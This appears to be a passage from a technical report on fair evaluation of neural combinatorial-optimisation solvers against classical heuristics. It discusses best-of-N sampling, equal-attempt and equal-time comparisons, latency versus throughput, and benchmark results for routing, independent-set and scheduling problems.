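They also gave one classical heuristic the full 1,280 samples. In the orienteering problem, a traveller has a limited distance and tries to collect as many prizes as possible. A heuristic that Tsiligirides published in 1984 builds a route one node at a time, as the network does, and can choose nodes greedily or at random. The gaps were as follows:

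| Nodes | Tsiligirides, greedy | Attention Model, greedy | Tsiligirides, best of 1,280 | Attention Model, best of 1,280 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24.25% | 3.64% | 1.62% | 1.56% |
| 100 | 22.59% | 4.75% | 8.05% | 1.55% |

With 20 nodes, the network's lead of more than 20 percentage points almost disappeared when both methods sampled. With 100 nodes, the network kept a clear lead, and even its single greedy route was better than the heuristic's best of 1,280. If Kool and colleagues had compared the network's 1,280 samples only with the greedy heuristic, the results for the two sizes would have looked much the same.

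### An older dispute about peak performance

Eiben and Jelasity had already criticised the habit of ranking algorithms by average performance in 2002. They were writing about evolutionary computation, which designs search methods that imitate natural selection. In practice, they wrote, people often want the best solution from a certain number of runs or days of computing, and then the average is not very relevant. They proposed measuring this "peak performance" by the best solution obtained.

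Birattari and Dorigo (2007), in *How to assess and report the performance of a stochastic algorithm*, tried to refute the main argument for reporting the best result, objecting that another researcher can't reproduce it. They agreed, however, that it is "perfectly legitimate" to run an algorithm N times and use the best result. *Probability and Certainty in the Performance of Evolutionary and Swarm Optimization Algorithms* (2022) quotes both sides and concludes that how to measure peak performance remained an open question.

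Much of the disagreement disappears if N is part of the method. If a researcher runs an algorithm on one instance until a good result appears and reports that result, the number depends on luck and on how long the researcher was willing to continue, so Birattari and Dorigo are right about this case. But when the method is "run 100 times and keep the best", anyone can repeat the whole procedure. Results will vary somewhat between repetitions, but the expected result is a fixed property of the algorithm and N. It is the point on the best-of-k curve at k = 100, and an average over thousands of instances measures it precisely.

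The 2022 paper recommends quantiles instead. A researcher might report the cost that the best 10% of runs reach, for example. Unlike the best result so far, this number doesn't keep improving as the researcher does more runs. It also lets users work out what to expect from their own budget. If a single run reaches some quality with probability p, then at least one of n independent runs reaches it with probability

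$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a quarter of all runs match or beat a given result, there is a 94% chance that at least one of ten runs will. For a learned solver, a quantile of its samples on each instance would serve the same purpose.

### Choosing among samples and choosing among runs

Papers can also select a whole experimental run, which is very different from selecting a sample. Suppose a researcher runs a solver over a test set of n instances R times, drawing N samples per instance each time. If $x_{r,i,j}$ is the cost of sample j for instance i in run r, then the mean cost in run r is

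$$C_r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{1\le j\le N} x_{r,i,j}.$$

The minimum in this formula is best-of-N. A user can apply it to a new instance because it needs only the costs of that instance's samples. If the researcher then reports $\min_r C_r$, the mean of the best run, a user can't repeat that selection on a new instance because it uses the results of the whole test set.

In an invented example, one run has gaps of 1% and 5% on two instances, and another has gaps of 4% and 3%. The means are 3% and 3.5%, so a researcher who reports only the better run reports 3%. That is lower than the mean gap a user should expect from one run, which is about 3.25% on this evidence. It is higher than the 2% a user gets by doing both runs and keeping the better solution for each instance (1% and 3%), which takes twice as many samples.

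If the runs differ only in their random draws, the winning run has no advantage on new instances. If they come from separately trained networks, one network may be better, and users can adopt it. Its score on the instances used to choose it is still likely to be too good, so the researcher should choose the network on one set of instances and report its score on another. This problem doesn't arise with the 16 networks of Bello and colleagues, because all of them solve every instance and the program keeps the shortest tour for each. Anyone with the networks can do the same.

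### A language model that draws eight samples

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers*, use best-of-N for two purposes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to read an instance as text and write out a solution. For each of seven problems, the model first learned from 500,000 instances solved by specialised solvers. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for solutions that were good and obeyed the constraints.

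The second reward matters because a language model can write a route that overloads a vehicle, whereas the Attention Model prevents this by blocking forbidden choices at every step. Best-of-N helps with both feasibility and solution quality. The program draws eight solutions, discards those that break a constraint, and keeps the best of the rest. A user can check the constraints as easily as the objective, so anyone can repeat this selection too.

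The seven problems include orienteering and the three from the start of this report. In minimum vertex cover, the goal is to choose the fewest nodes that touch every edge. The two scheduling problems both involve finishing a set of jobs on several machines as early as possible. In a flow shop all jobs visit the machines in the same order, and in a job shop each job has its own order. On a test set of mixed sizes, Jiang and colleagues found the following, with times per instance:

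| Problem | Valid, one solution | Valid, best of 8 | Gap, one solution | Gap, best of 8 | Time, one solution | Time, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 91% | 100% | 2.32% | 1.07% | 7.0 s | 11.7 s |
| Orienteering | 92% | 100% | 4.25% | 1.85% | 4.6 s | 10.8 s |
| Vehicle routing | 80% | 100% | 8.27% | 4.53% | 6.9 s | 11.3 s |
| Independent set | 83% | 94% | 1.34% | 1.04% | 3.2 s | 4.0 s |
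| Vertex cover | 98% | 100% | 2.39% | 1.29% | 4.8 s | 7.1 s |
| Flow shop | 100% | 100% | 2.12% | 1.03% | 1.8 s | 3.1 s |
| Job shop | 100% | 100% | 10.94% | 8.20% | 10.7 s | 20.7 s |

Sampling eight solutions took 1.75 times as long as generating one on average, which supports the argument from parallel computing. It roughly halved the gap on five of the problems. The improvement is probably larger than the change in the gaps, because the averages appear to leave out instances without a valid solution. For example, one of the other language models in the paper has a reported gap of 0.00% on the independent set problem, although it solved only 1% of the instances. On vehicle routing, the mean gap of 8.27% for single solutions would then cover only the 80% of instances where they were valid, while the best-of-8 average also includes the rest.

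Jiang and colleagues compared the model with classical methods on separate sets of small, medium and large instances, 100 of each. With eight samples, the model had the lowest mean gap on all seven problems at the small and medium sizes. The large instances had 70 to 100 nodes, or 15 to 20 jobs and machines for scheduling, and there the results were mixed. An appendix varies N on large instances, and its results for eight samples match the main comparison almost exactly, so the two can go side by side. Percentages in brackets are the shares of instances with a valid solution, where below 100%:

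| Problem, large instances | One solution | Best of 8 | Best of 16 | Best classical method compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 3.41% (82%) | 1.34% | 1.08% | 3.59%, OR-Tools |
| Orienteering | 4.40% (77%) | 2.15% | 1.70% | 7.95%, ant colony |
| Vehicle routing | 11.80% (72%) | 7.24% | 6.04% | 6.12%, savings |
| Independent set | 1.34% (52%) | 2.29% (75%) | 2.28% (76%) | 3.36%, degree-based greedy |
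| Vertex cover | 3.69% (92%) | 2.35% | 1.90% | 2.21%, degree-based greedy |
| Flow shop | 4.48% | 2.62% | 1.98% | 3.56%, NEH |
| Job shop | 23.37% (99%) | 16.25% | 14.45% | 27.35%, shortest job first |

With eight samples, the model did worse on vehicle routing than the savings rule, which starts with a separate route for each customer and merges routes where this saves distance. It also did slightly worse than the greedy rule on vertex cover. On independent sets, its mean gap was lower than the greedy rule's, but it found no valid set for a quarter of the graphs. If those graphs count as failures, the greedy rule did better, coming within 10% of the optimum on 83% of the graphs, compared with 65% for the model.

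In several of these comparisons, the winner depends on N. The model's single solutions were worse than those of NEH, a simple rule that inserts jobs into a schedule one by one, but its best of eight was better. With 16 samples, it also beat the savings rule and the greedy rule for vertex cover. A reader who accepts the best of N as the solver's proper result still needs to know N, because the paper would have reported more wins with 16 samples and fewer with one.

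The classical heuristics sometimes had far more attempts than the model. For orienteering, Jiang and colleagues gave the Tsiligirides heuristic 1,280 samples per instance, and its gap on large instances was 13.80%. On the travelling salesman problem, they ran an ant colony method, which builds many tours and favours the edges that appeared in good ones. With 100 ants and 500 iterations, it built about 50,000 tours and finished with a gap of 36.69%. The model did far better with eight samples in both cases, so the number of attempts can't explain those wins. But the ant colony result was even worse than that of the nearest neighbour rule (26.19%), which suggests a weak implementation or poor settings.

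Jiang and colleagues also state that they ran each experiment with language models three times and reported the best result. If they picked the best of three complete runs, the effect was probably small. The gaps on vehicle routing had a standard deviation of 3.5 points across instances, so the mean of 100 instances would have a standard error of 0.35 points, and the best of three such means would understate the gap by about 0.3 points on average. That figure is an upper limit if the three runs used the same instances. If they kept the best of the three solutions for each instance, "best of 8" was really the best of 24, and the effect could be several times larger. Other language models in the paper had the same benefit, but the classical heuristics did not.

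Strong classical solvers did better than the simple ones. On the test set of mixed sizes, HGS had a gap of −0.19% on vehicle routing, against 4.53% for the model's best of eight. The reference solutions came from LKH-3, which had also produced the model's training examples for both routing problems. Gurobi, a general exact solver that Jiang and colleagues stopped after about 11 seconds, found optimal independent sets and had a gap of 2.45% on job shop scheduling, against the model's 8.20%, but its gap on vehicle routing was 35.09%. According to the paper's abstract, the model surpasses "domain-specific heuristics", but the results better fit the narrower claim in the discussion that it can outperform simple ones, especially on smaller instances.

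## The view that both sides should get the same number of attempts

If a learned solver may produce N solutions and keep the best, a heuristic may do the same. Repetition then favors neither side, because two equally good solvers with N attempts each will each win half the instances. Researchers already apply this rule when they compare learned solvers with one another. Bae calls a fixed sample budget on every instance "a sensible convention for comparing methods", and the same reasoning applies when one of the methods is hand-designed.

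When both solvers get the same number of attempts, any remaining lead comes from real properties of the leading solver, because its solutions are better on average or vary more. A solver that wins at one number of attempts may still not win at another, as in the invented example where the two curves would cross at about 18,000 attempts.

Counting attempts also lets other researchers reproduce the budget exactly, because the count doesn't depend on the processor or the programming language.

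### Getting N different solutions from a deterministic heuristic

Before repetition can help a deterministic heuristic, a researcher has to introduce some variation. How best to do this depends on the problem.

At each step of degree-based greedy for independent sets, several nodes often share the lowest number of neighbours, so breaking ties at random is often enough to make repeated runs give different solutions. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026), which uses independent sets to choose test questions for language models, notes that the greedy rule is deterministic only with a fixed way to break ties. Random tie-breaking does nothing for nearest neighbour on random cities, because two distances are almost never exactly equal.

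Nearest neighbour can start from each city in turn, as POMO does, which gives up to 100 different tours of 100 cities. In vehicle routing, the sweep heuristic assigns customers to vehicles in the order that a line rotating around the depot reaches them, so changing the starting angle can change the routes. *Reinforcement Learning for Solving the Vehicle Routing Problem* (2018) gave this heuristic random starting angles. It also randomised the savings rule by choosing among the best few merges, then repeated the procedure and kept the best result. Its learned solver still found shorter routes on almost every instance with 50 or 100 customers.

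One can give almost any heuristic several attempts by slightly changing its input each time. For example, one could multiply each distance by its own random factor between 0.95 and 1.05, run the heuristic, and measure the resulting tour with the true distances. POMO's rotations and reflections would not help nearest neighbour, because it uses only distances, and they leave those unchanged.

The most general method is to choose at random among the best few moves at each step. The Greedy Randomized Adaptive Search Procedure (GRASP) builds solutions this way, improves each one by local search, and repeats. Mezmaz and Danoy (2026), in *LM-GRASP*, give the usual rule for deciding which moves are good enough. If $c(e)$ is the cost of adding element $e$, and $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest such costs at this step, the candidates are

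$$\text{RCL}(\alpha) = \{e : c(e) \le c_{\min} + \alpha\,(c_{\max} - c_{\min})\}.$$

RCL stands for restricted candidate list, and the procedure picks one of its members with equal probability. Suppose the unvisited cities are 2, 3, 5 and 12 km away. With α = 0.2 the limit is 4 km, so the next city is one of the nearest two. With α = 0 the rule is purely greedy, and with α = 1 it picks any city at random. The Tsiligirides heuristic for orienteering, which did much better with 1,280 samples than with one, uses a variant. It considers the four nodes with the best ratio of prize to distance and picks one with probability proportional to the fourth power of its ratio.

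Too much randomness makes the attempts worse. *Bilinear Assignment Problem* (2017) tested a randomised greedy rule with lists of two, four and six candidates, and omitted the six-candidate version from its results table because that version performed poorly. In an extreme case, Wu and colleagues looked for large independent sets in random graphs with 30,000 nodes and an average of 30 neighbours per node. Degree-based greedy found sets of 4,464 nodes on average, while a rule that adds any remaining node at random found only 3,429, a gap that no practical number of repetitions would close.

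The normal model gives a rough idea of how much deterioration is acceptable. The best of 20 attempts lies about 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. If randomisation makes the average tour one percentage point longer, 20 attempts beat the deterministic original only if their standard deviation is more than about 0.54 points. The user can also include the deterministic solution among the 20, so that the result is never worse than the original.

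Some papers give the heuristic many attempts. *N(CO)²* (2026), on planning a route when travel costs are uncertain, ran its hand-made heuristic 100 times per graph and kept the path with the highest reward.

Unequal attempts can also favour the classical side. *A Benchmark for Maximum Cut* (Nath and Kuhnle, 2024) compared solvers that split a graph's nodes into two groups to maximise the total weight of the edges between the groups. Each randomised method ran from 50 random starts and kept its best result, while each deterministic method ran once. S2V-DQN, a learned solver that adds one node at a time, is deterministic, so it ran once. It tied with forward greedy, a classical rule that also adds one node at a time and ran once, on one of 16 graph families and beat it on the other 15. It lost on six families to reversible greedy, which can also remove nodes and had 50 starts. Part of that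 difference comes from the ability to remove nodes, but part may come from the other 49 starts. LS-DQN, which uses a network to decide when reversible greedy should stop, also had 50 starts and beat ordinary reversible greedy on all 16 families.

### Twenty attempts each on independent sets

Wu and colleagues applied the equal-attempts rule most explicitly. They ran degree-based greedy 20 times with random tie-breaking, to match the 20 samples from each learned solver, and kept the largest set.

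The tests covered four learned solvers. LTFT adds one node at a time, like the greedy algorithm, but a trained network chooses the node. LwD, trained by reinforcement learning, can add several nodes per step. Neither can remove a node later. The other two, DIFUSCO and DiffUCO, are diffusion models. DIFUSCO was trained on independent sets found by ReduMIS, while DiffUCO was trained without solved examples.

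Wu and colleagues used four types of graph. Erdős–Rényi graphs join random pairs of nodes. Barabási–Albert graphs grow one node at a time, and each new node links to m existing ones, with a higher chance of linking to those that already have many links. RB graphs come from a random constraint problem and are meant to be hard. The real-world graphs came from Reddit discussions and scientific collaborations. For the first two types, Wu and colleagues varied size and density and used eight test graphs per setting. They used 100 test graphs from each real-world collection, and trained each solver on 4,000 graphs, normally of the same type as the test graphs.

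The classical methods, including both versions of KaMIS, ran on one processor thread with a limit of 24 hours per graph. On graphs with up to 3,000 nodes, ReduMIS took at most 75 minutes. The learned solvers had 96 hours for training on an A100 graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, and DiffUCO had four of these processors. None of the learned solvers could train on graphs with more than 3,000 nodes within these limits, whereas ReduMIS handled graphs with a million nodes.

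The table shows the average set sizes for some of the settings. ReduMIS ran once, and all the other methods had 20 attempts.

| Graphs | Greedy | LTFT | DIFUSCO | LwD | DiffUCO | ReduMIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi, 100 nodes, average degree 10 | 29.25 | 28.62 | 30.25 | 30.38 | 30.02 | 30.50 |
| Erdős–Rényi, 1,000 nodes, average degree 10 | 303.25 | 297.00 | 303.88 | 311.25 | 311.67 | 316.13 |
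| Erdős–Rényi, 1,000 nodes, average degree 100 | 60.63 | 60.88 | 55.38 | 63.88 | 63.55 | 66.63 |
| Erdős–Rényi, 1,000 nodes, average degree 300 | 22.25 | 22.62 | 20.88 | 19.12 | 18.36 | 25.75 |
| Erdős–Rényi, 3,000 nodes, average degree 100 | 183.63 | 184.00 | 171.38 | 190.75 | 194.07 | 201.50 |
| Barabási–Albert, 300 nodes, m = 50 | 38.00 | 41.75 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| Barabási–Albert, 1,000 nodes, m = 15 | 232.75 | 224.25 | 236.38 | 243.12 | 240.75 | 246.38 |
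| RB, 800 to 1,200 nodes | 39.16 | 38.32 | 36.22 | 32.55 | 38.91 | 42.95 |
| Reddit, about 500 nodes | 350.73 | 343.35 | 350.72 | 350.73 | 350.69 | 350.66 |

LwD and DiffUCO usually did better than greedy. On Erdős–Rényi graphs, each beat it in 10 of 11 settings, leaving out one where two of the paper's tables disagree about the greedy result. The exception was graphs with 1,000 nodes and an average degree of 300, where neither was properly trained. LwD had completed only 1,500 of its 20,000 training steps when time ran out, and DiffUCO used a network trained on sparser graphs. DIFUSCO beat greedy in 4 of 11 settings and did much worse on dense graphs.

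Giving both sides the same number of attempts could easily change whether LTFT beats greedy. LTFT won in 6 of 13 settings, always by less than half a node on average. Its lead at 1,000 nodes and degree 100 was two extra nodes in total across all eight graphs. At 1,000 nodes and degree 30, LTFT averaged 150 and greedy averaged 151. If single greedy runs had a standard deviation of one node, the best of 20 would exceed a typical run by nearly two nodes, so LTFT would probably have beaten a single greedy run in that setting.

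On the Barabási–Albert graphs with 300 nodes, some learned solvers clearly propose better solutions than the greedy rule does. Each graph begins with 50 unlinked nodes, which form the largest independent set that any method found. Later nodes are more likely to link to well-connected ones, so the original 50 end up with many neighbours and the greedy rule tends not to pick them. All 20 greedy runs share this bias, so repeating the rule hardly helps. Three of the learned solvers found the full set of 50.

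On the large RB graphs, every learned solver did worse than greedy. On the Reddit graphs, almost all methods did equally well, probably because these graphs are sparse and easy. No learned solver beat ReduMIS in any random-graph setting, although several tied with it.

Researchers had already disputed whether graph networks can beat greedy algorithms on this problem. *On the Slow Convergence to Trivial Solutions of Algorithms* (2026) argues from theory that a learned solver should be judged against what simple local algorithms achieve on graphs of the same size, and that its closeness to a limit derived for infinitely large graphs is a poor guide to its practical quality.

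### How closely the networks follow the greedy rule

Wu and colleagues also looked at how the solvers choose nodes. LTFT adds nodes one at a time, so its choices can be checked for how often it picks the node with the fewest remaining neighbours, as greedy does. On Erdős–Rényi graphs with an average degree of at least 30, it did so in more than 85% of steps in all but one setting. Where LTFT followed this rule less often, it did worse than greedy. A network that makes nearly the same choices as greedy would be expected to get nearly the same results from 20 attempts.

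Methods such as ReduMIS and DIFUSCO don't build their sets in one fixed order, so Wu and colleagues reconstructed an order from the finished set, which they call serialization. The procedure repeatedly picks the node in the set with the fewest remaining neighbours, then deletes that node and its neighbours from the graph. At each step, it checks whether any other remaining node has even fewer neighbours. If none does, greedy could have made the same choice. Ties are again broken at random, so they repeated the procedure 100 times per solution and kept the order that agreed with greedy most often.

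ReduMIS and LwD both departed from the greedy rule in the first third of their choices and mostly agreed with it in the rest. DIFUSCO agreed with it less often throughout. This suggests that good solvers gain their advantage early, when choosing the lowest-degree node can be short-sighted, though the reconstructed order may not be the order in which a solver built its set.

Wu and colleagues found similar evidence when they applied local search to the finished sets of most methods. On Erdős–Rényi graphs with 3,000 nodes and an average degree of 30, local search added 29 nodes to DIFUSCO's sets, 4 to greedy's and fewer than 1 to LwD's. DIFUSCO still finished behind greedy, with 443 nodes against 456. LwD reached 474, and ReduMIS, which has local search built in, reached 493.

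### Attempts that differ in cost

The main objection to counting attempts is that one attempt can take far more computation than another. To build one tour of 100 cities, nearest neighbour compares 4,950 distances, which compiled code can do in microseconds. The Attention Model scores 100 cities at each of 100 steps using vectors of 128 numbers, so a single sample takes at least 1.28 million multiplications. With the same number of attempts, the network would do on the order of a hundred times as much arithmetic. Mezmaz and Danoy replaced GRASP's candidate list with a network trained during the search, and they avoided this problem by giving both versions five hours.

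On the best-of-k curve for the randomised heuristic in the invented example, going from 1,280 attempts to 128,000 would lower the expected best gap from 2.34% to about 1.78%, if the normal model still held. That could decide a close comparison, but it is a small improvement for a hundredfold increase in attempts.

Program search with language models raises the same question. In code evolution, a model writes a program, an automatic scorer evaluates it, and the model then tries to improve earlier programs. The simple alternative is to sample programs independently from one prompt and keep the best. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave each method 20 dollars per problem on nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an evolution system, on four of them. A variant that showed the model a random selection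 of earlier working programs matched or beat it on six. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so individual results could be luck. On ten optimisation tasks, they instead gave each method the same number of attempts, 50 programs, and independent sampling won eight.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, counted the tokens, or word fragments, that a model reads and writes. An evolution system used about six times as many tokens per program as independent sampling, mainly because its prompts included earlier programs. With equal tokens, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of system and task. It won the other three, all on one geometry problem, by 23% to 28%. However, switching from equal attempts to equal tokens made little difference by itself, reducing evolution's average lead from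 9% to 7% when programs that had exploited faulty scorers were excluded. The results of independent sampling had nearly levelled off on most tasks, so six times as many samples added little. With another language model, evolution's average lead on three of the tasks was 30% even with equal tokens.

Counting attempts still makes sense when testing a solution costs much more than producing it. Gideoni and colleagues also compared methods for designing systems of several language-model calls, where testing one design typically costs $1 to $10. They limited independent sampling to 50 tested designs, compared with about 60 for ShinkaEvolve. This reason doesn't apply to ordinary routing, where measuring a tour takes almost no computation.

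### What counts as one attempt

For a solver based on local search, even the number of attempts is unclear. A 2-opt search on 100 cities can choose among 4,850 moves, each of which would produce a different complete tour. The program evaluates a move from only the lengths of the two edges it removes and the two it adds. If each of these tours counted as an attempt, a budget of 1,280 would run out before the search had checked every first move.

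Counting each whole run as one attempt has the opposite problem, because equal attempts would give the heuristic far more computation than the network. In the vehicle-routing comparison by Kool and colleagues, running LKH-3 once on every instance took 13 hours. Running it 1,280 times per instance would have taken the same machine almost two years.

Wu and colleagues had the same difficulty with ReduMIS. A single run combines and improves a population of sets, so neither one run nor 20 would clearly be equivalent to 20 samples from a network. They gave greedy and the learned solvers the same number of attempts, but gave ReduMIS one run with a time limit. The comparison with greedy therefore tests whether a network makes better proposals than a simple rule. The comparison with ReduMIS tests whether the learned solver finds larger sets than the best classical program when the two run on different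 hardware with different time limits.

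## The view that both sides should get the same computing time

On this view, a fair comparison gives the neural solver and the classical heuristic the same computing time on each instance and then compares the best solution each has found, because users care about how long they wait rather than how many samples a solver draws.

A time limit also lets each method use the time in its own way, so there is no need to define what counts as one attempt. LKH can use a second for internal trials, HGS for combining and improving routes, and the Attention Model for sampling. Some solvers have no natural sample count. *RsGCN* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a network only once per instance, to estimate which cities are neighbours in a good tour. A search based on 2-opt then rebuilds and improves a tour until time runs out.

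The method that does better with equal time can do worse with equal attempts. In the invented example with mean gaps of 6% and 4%, the learned solver trailed the randomised heuristic until each had made about 18,000 attempts. Suppose that one sample takes a millisecond and one run of the heuristic takes 100 milliseconds. After 2.5 seconds, the heuristic has finished 25 runs and its expected best gap is 3.02%. The learned solver has drawn 2,500 samples, and its expected best gap under the normal model is 2.50%. If the speeds were swapped, the expected best gap would be 2.25% for the heuristic and 4.03% for the learned solver.

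### One instance or ten thousand

Computing time can mean latency or throughput. Latency is the time between submitting one instance and receiving its solution. Throughput is the number of instances a machine solves per second when it has many to work on. Papers on learned solvers often report the total time for a test set of 10,000 instances, which measures throughput. Dividing that total by 10,000 gives an average time per instance that can be far below the latency.

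Suppose a network builds a tour of 100 cities in 100 steps, and a graphics processor (GPU) needs 5 milliseconds per step. Each step depends on the one before, so the steps must run in sequence, and one instance takes half a second. Most of the GPU is idle during that time. If the GPU works on 10,000 instances together, each step takes longer, say 600 milliseconds, but adds a city to all 10,000 tours. The whole set then takes 60 seconds, an average of 6 milliseconds per instance, although no tour is finished until the 60 seconds are up.

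Now suppose a classical heuristic finds equally good tours in 0.1 seconds each on one thread of an ordinary processor (CPU). A thread is a single sequence of instructions, and a large CPU can run dozens at once.

| What the researcher measures | Network on a GPU | Heuristic on a CPU |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 instances, one CPU thread | 60 s | 1,000 s |
| 10,000 instances, 32 CPU threads | 60 s | 31 s |
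| One instance alone | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |

The network is 17 times as fast in the first row, half as fast in the second and a fifth as fast in the third, although neither program has changed. A parcel company that plans thousands of routes overnight needs high throughput, but a dispatcher whose van has just broken down needs low latency. A paper that reports only the total time for 10,000 instances doesn't show how long a single instance takes.

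The distinction also determines how much time extra samples add. Best-of-N can add almost none for the dispatcher, because a GPU with only one instance to solve can often draw many more samples in the same time, as in the tests by Bello and colleagues. It can still multiply the parcel company's computing time, because a full GPU has no such spare capacity. In *How Good Is Neural Combinatorial Optimization?* (2022), Liu, Zhang and colleagues timed POMO on 10,000 instances with 100 cities, using batch sizes that filled the GPU's memory. The run with one map per instance took 12.6 seconds. The run with all eight rotated and reflected maps produced eight times as many tours and took 87.7 seconds, about seven times as long.

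A classical heuristic can use spare capacity in a similar way. If its search is sequential, 32 threads won't make one run faster, but they can run it with 32 different random seeds at once. Keeping the best result then takes roughly the time of a single run.

### Comparing times from different hardware

Classical routing programs usually run on one CPU thread and are written in an efficient language such as C++. Learned solvers run on GPUs and use Python, which mixes slow interpreted code with fast libraries. *Guidelines for the Computational Testing of Machine Learning approaches* (Accorsi, Lodi and Vigo, 2021) advises machine-learning researchers on how to make comparisons between the two convincing to specialists in operations research, the field behind most classical routing methods. It recommends that they also report how long a learned solver takes on a single CPU thread.

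If that would take too long, they suggest publishing enough information to estimate it. Let $T$ be the total time with the GPU, $f$ the fraction of that time that the network's calculations take, and $s$ the factor by which the GPU speeds them up. Everything else already runs on one CPU thread, so the estimated single-thread time is

$$T_{\text{CPU}} = T\,(1 - f + f s).$$

If a solver takes 10 seconds and spends 8 of them on the network, which the GPU runs 50 times faster than one CPU thread, it would need 2 + 8 × 50 = 402 seconds on one thread. Another option is to estimate how many CPU cores would match the GPU.

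A researcher may also have to compare times from different CPUs, for example when a rival solver's code is unavailable. Routing researchers then often scale the times by the processors' ratings in PassMark's published benchmarks. In an example from Accorsi and colleagues, an Intel Xeon E3-1245 v5 has a single-thread rating of 2277 and an older Core2 Duo T5500 has 594. The ratio is about 3.83, so 100 seconds on the older processor count as about 26 on the newer one. They call this conversion rough because the processor is only one of the components that affect speed. The conversion also assumes that each program used a single thread on an otherwise idle computer.

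The single-thread rule makes classical programs easy to compare with one another, but it removes a neural network's main advantage. A network consists largely of matrix multiplications, which a GPU can split among thousands of small processing units. A user who owns a GPU would never wait the 402 seconds in the example. Accorsi and colleagues agree that a company should use the best hardware it has. They want the single-thread figure for experiments, because algorithms are easier to compare when their set-ups differ less. They point out that classical methods lose speed under the rule too. For instance, a GPU version of one procedure common in exact routing solvers ran up to 40 times faster than the sequential version.

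The alternative is to let each side use a whole machine. Liu and colleagues objected that earlier studies had generally compared a GPU with a single CPU thread, so they ran the classical solvers on 32 threads, with one instance on each. This is closer to what a user would do, but the result depends on the machine. With 64 equally fast threads, the classical times would halve and the GPU's would stay the same. GPUs and CPU threads have no common unit of size, so anyone comparing them at equal time must also decide how much hardware each side gets, for example based on energy use.

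### How solutions improve over time

A comparison made at one time limit might come out differently at another. An anytime curve avoids this problem by plotting the best solution found so far against elapsed time. Accorsi and colleagues recommend these curves, which they call convergence profiles, and advise averaging randomised methods over multiple runs, typically 10 or 50. For a sampler that draws solutions one after another at a steady rate, the anytime curve is the best-of-k curve with seconds instead of samples on the horizontal axis.

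The table compares two invented solvers on one instance. Each row gives a time and the gap of the best solution found by then, which holds until the time in the next row.

| Time | Learned solver | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | no solution yet | 5% |
| 0.5 s | no solution yet | 2% |
| 1 s | 1% | 2% |
| 2 s | 1% | 1.2% |
| 4 s | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 5 s to 10 s | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The heuristic wins at time limits under one second and at limits of five seconds or more, and the learned solver wins in between. A paper that tested only a three-second limit would correctly report that the learned solver wins at that limit, but it could mislead a user who has a minute of computing time.

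One can also fix the solution quality and measure how long each method takes to reach it. The learned solver reaches a gap of 1% after one second and the heuristic after five. For a target of 0.5%, the heuristic still needs five seconds and the learned solver never reaches it. Time to target is useful when one method normally runs for much longer than the other, because the slower method may have passed the faster one's result early on. Exact solvers are an extreme case because they may find the best solution quickly and then spend most of their time proving that nothing better exists. Accorsi and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting when the solver found its last solution.

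The primal integral reduces the whole curve to one number. Accorsi and colleagues credit it to Achterberg, Berthold and Hendel, who introduced it in 2012 for exact solvers. If $p(t)$ is the gap of the best solution at time $t$, and counts as 100% until there is a solution, then

$$P(T) = \int_0^T p(t)\,dt.$$

A lower integral is better, and a solver can lower it by finding better solutions or by finding them sooner. Over ten seconds, the heuristic in the table scores 19.6 percent-seconds and the learned solver 107.8, but 100 of the 107.8 come from the first second, before the learned solver had returned any solution. If the clock started at one second, the scores would be 6.6 and 7.8. The integral therefore depends heavily on the convention for the time before the first solution, which matters for networks that return all their samples at once. Showing readers the curve itself avoids the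 need for this convention.

### Benchmarks that set common rules

The evaluation by Liu and colleagues was an early attempt to apply such rules to the travelling salesman problem. They gave every solver the same computer, with a TITAN RTX graphics card, and up to an hour per instance. They also measured time to target by stopping two classical solvers as soon as they matched POMO's solution quality. These were LKH and EAX, a genetic algorithm that combines the edges of good tours. The times below are for test sets of 10,000 instances:

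| Cities | POMO, one map | POMO, eight maps | LKH, to POMO's quality | EAX, to POMO's quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, clustered | 2.6 s | 17.0 s | 207 s | 268 s |
| 100, uniform | 12.6 s | 87.7 s | 263 s | 367 s |
| 100, clustered | 12.8 s | 93.1 s | 294 s | 341 s |

Liu and colleagues concluded that on small random instances, the learned solver usually needed at most a tenth of the resources to reach the same quality. With one map, POMO exceeded that, running 21 to 80 times as fast as LKH. With eight maps, the claim holds for 50 cities but not for 100, where POMO was only about three times as fast. The table has one LKH time for two levels of POMO quality, so one of the two ratios must be slightly off. The error is small because LKH's full run on the uniform 100-city instances took only 314 seconds and came within 0.005% of the optimum.

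Even the factor of three depends on the classical solver. In earlier tests by Kool, van Hoof and Welling, Concorde solved 10,000 such instances to optimality in 3 minutes. Those tests used a different machine, also running 32 instances at a time, but Concorde took less time than LKH needed to match POMO in the tests by Liu and colleagues. They left Concorde out because it takes too long on very large instances. NeuroLKH, a hybrid in which a network chooses the edges that LKH considers, took 75 seconds on the uniform instances, compared with 88 seconds for POMO with eight maps. Its gap was 0.0004%, compared with POMO's 0.13%.

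The advantage didn't extend to larger problems. Liu and colleagues didn't test POMO on 500 cities because it scaled too poorly. NeuroLKH took 2,695 seconds on 1,000 clustered instances of that size, while ordinary LKH took 314.

In the same year, the organisers of a public contest imposed common rules by running every team's code themselves. *The EURO Meets NeurIPS 2022 Vehicle Routing Competition* (Kool, Bliek et al., 2023) describes the contest, in which about 50 teams submitted programs for vehicle routing with delivery time windows. Each program ran on one CPU core and one GPU, with a limit in the final of 5 to 15 minutes per instance, depending on its size. The instances came from a US grocery delivery service and had 200 to 900 customers. In a second, dynamic version of the problem, orders arrived during the day, and each hour the program had two minutes to decide which to send out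 and which to hold back.

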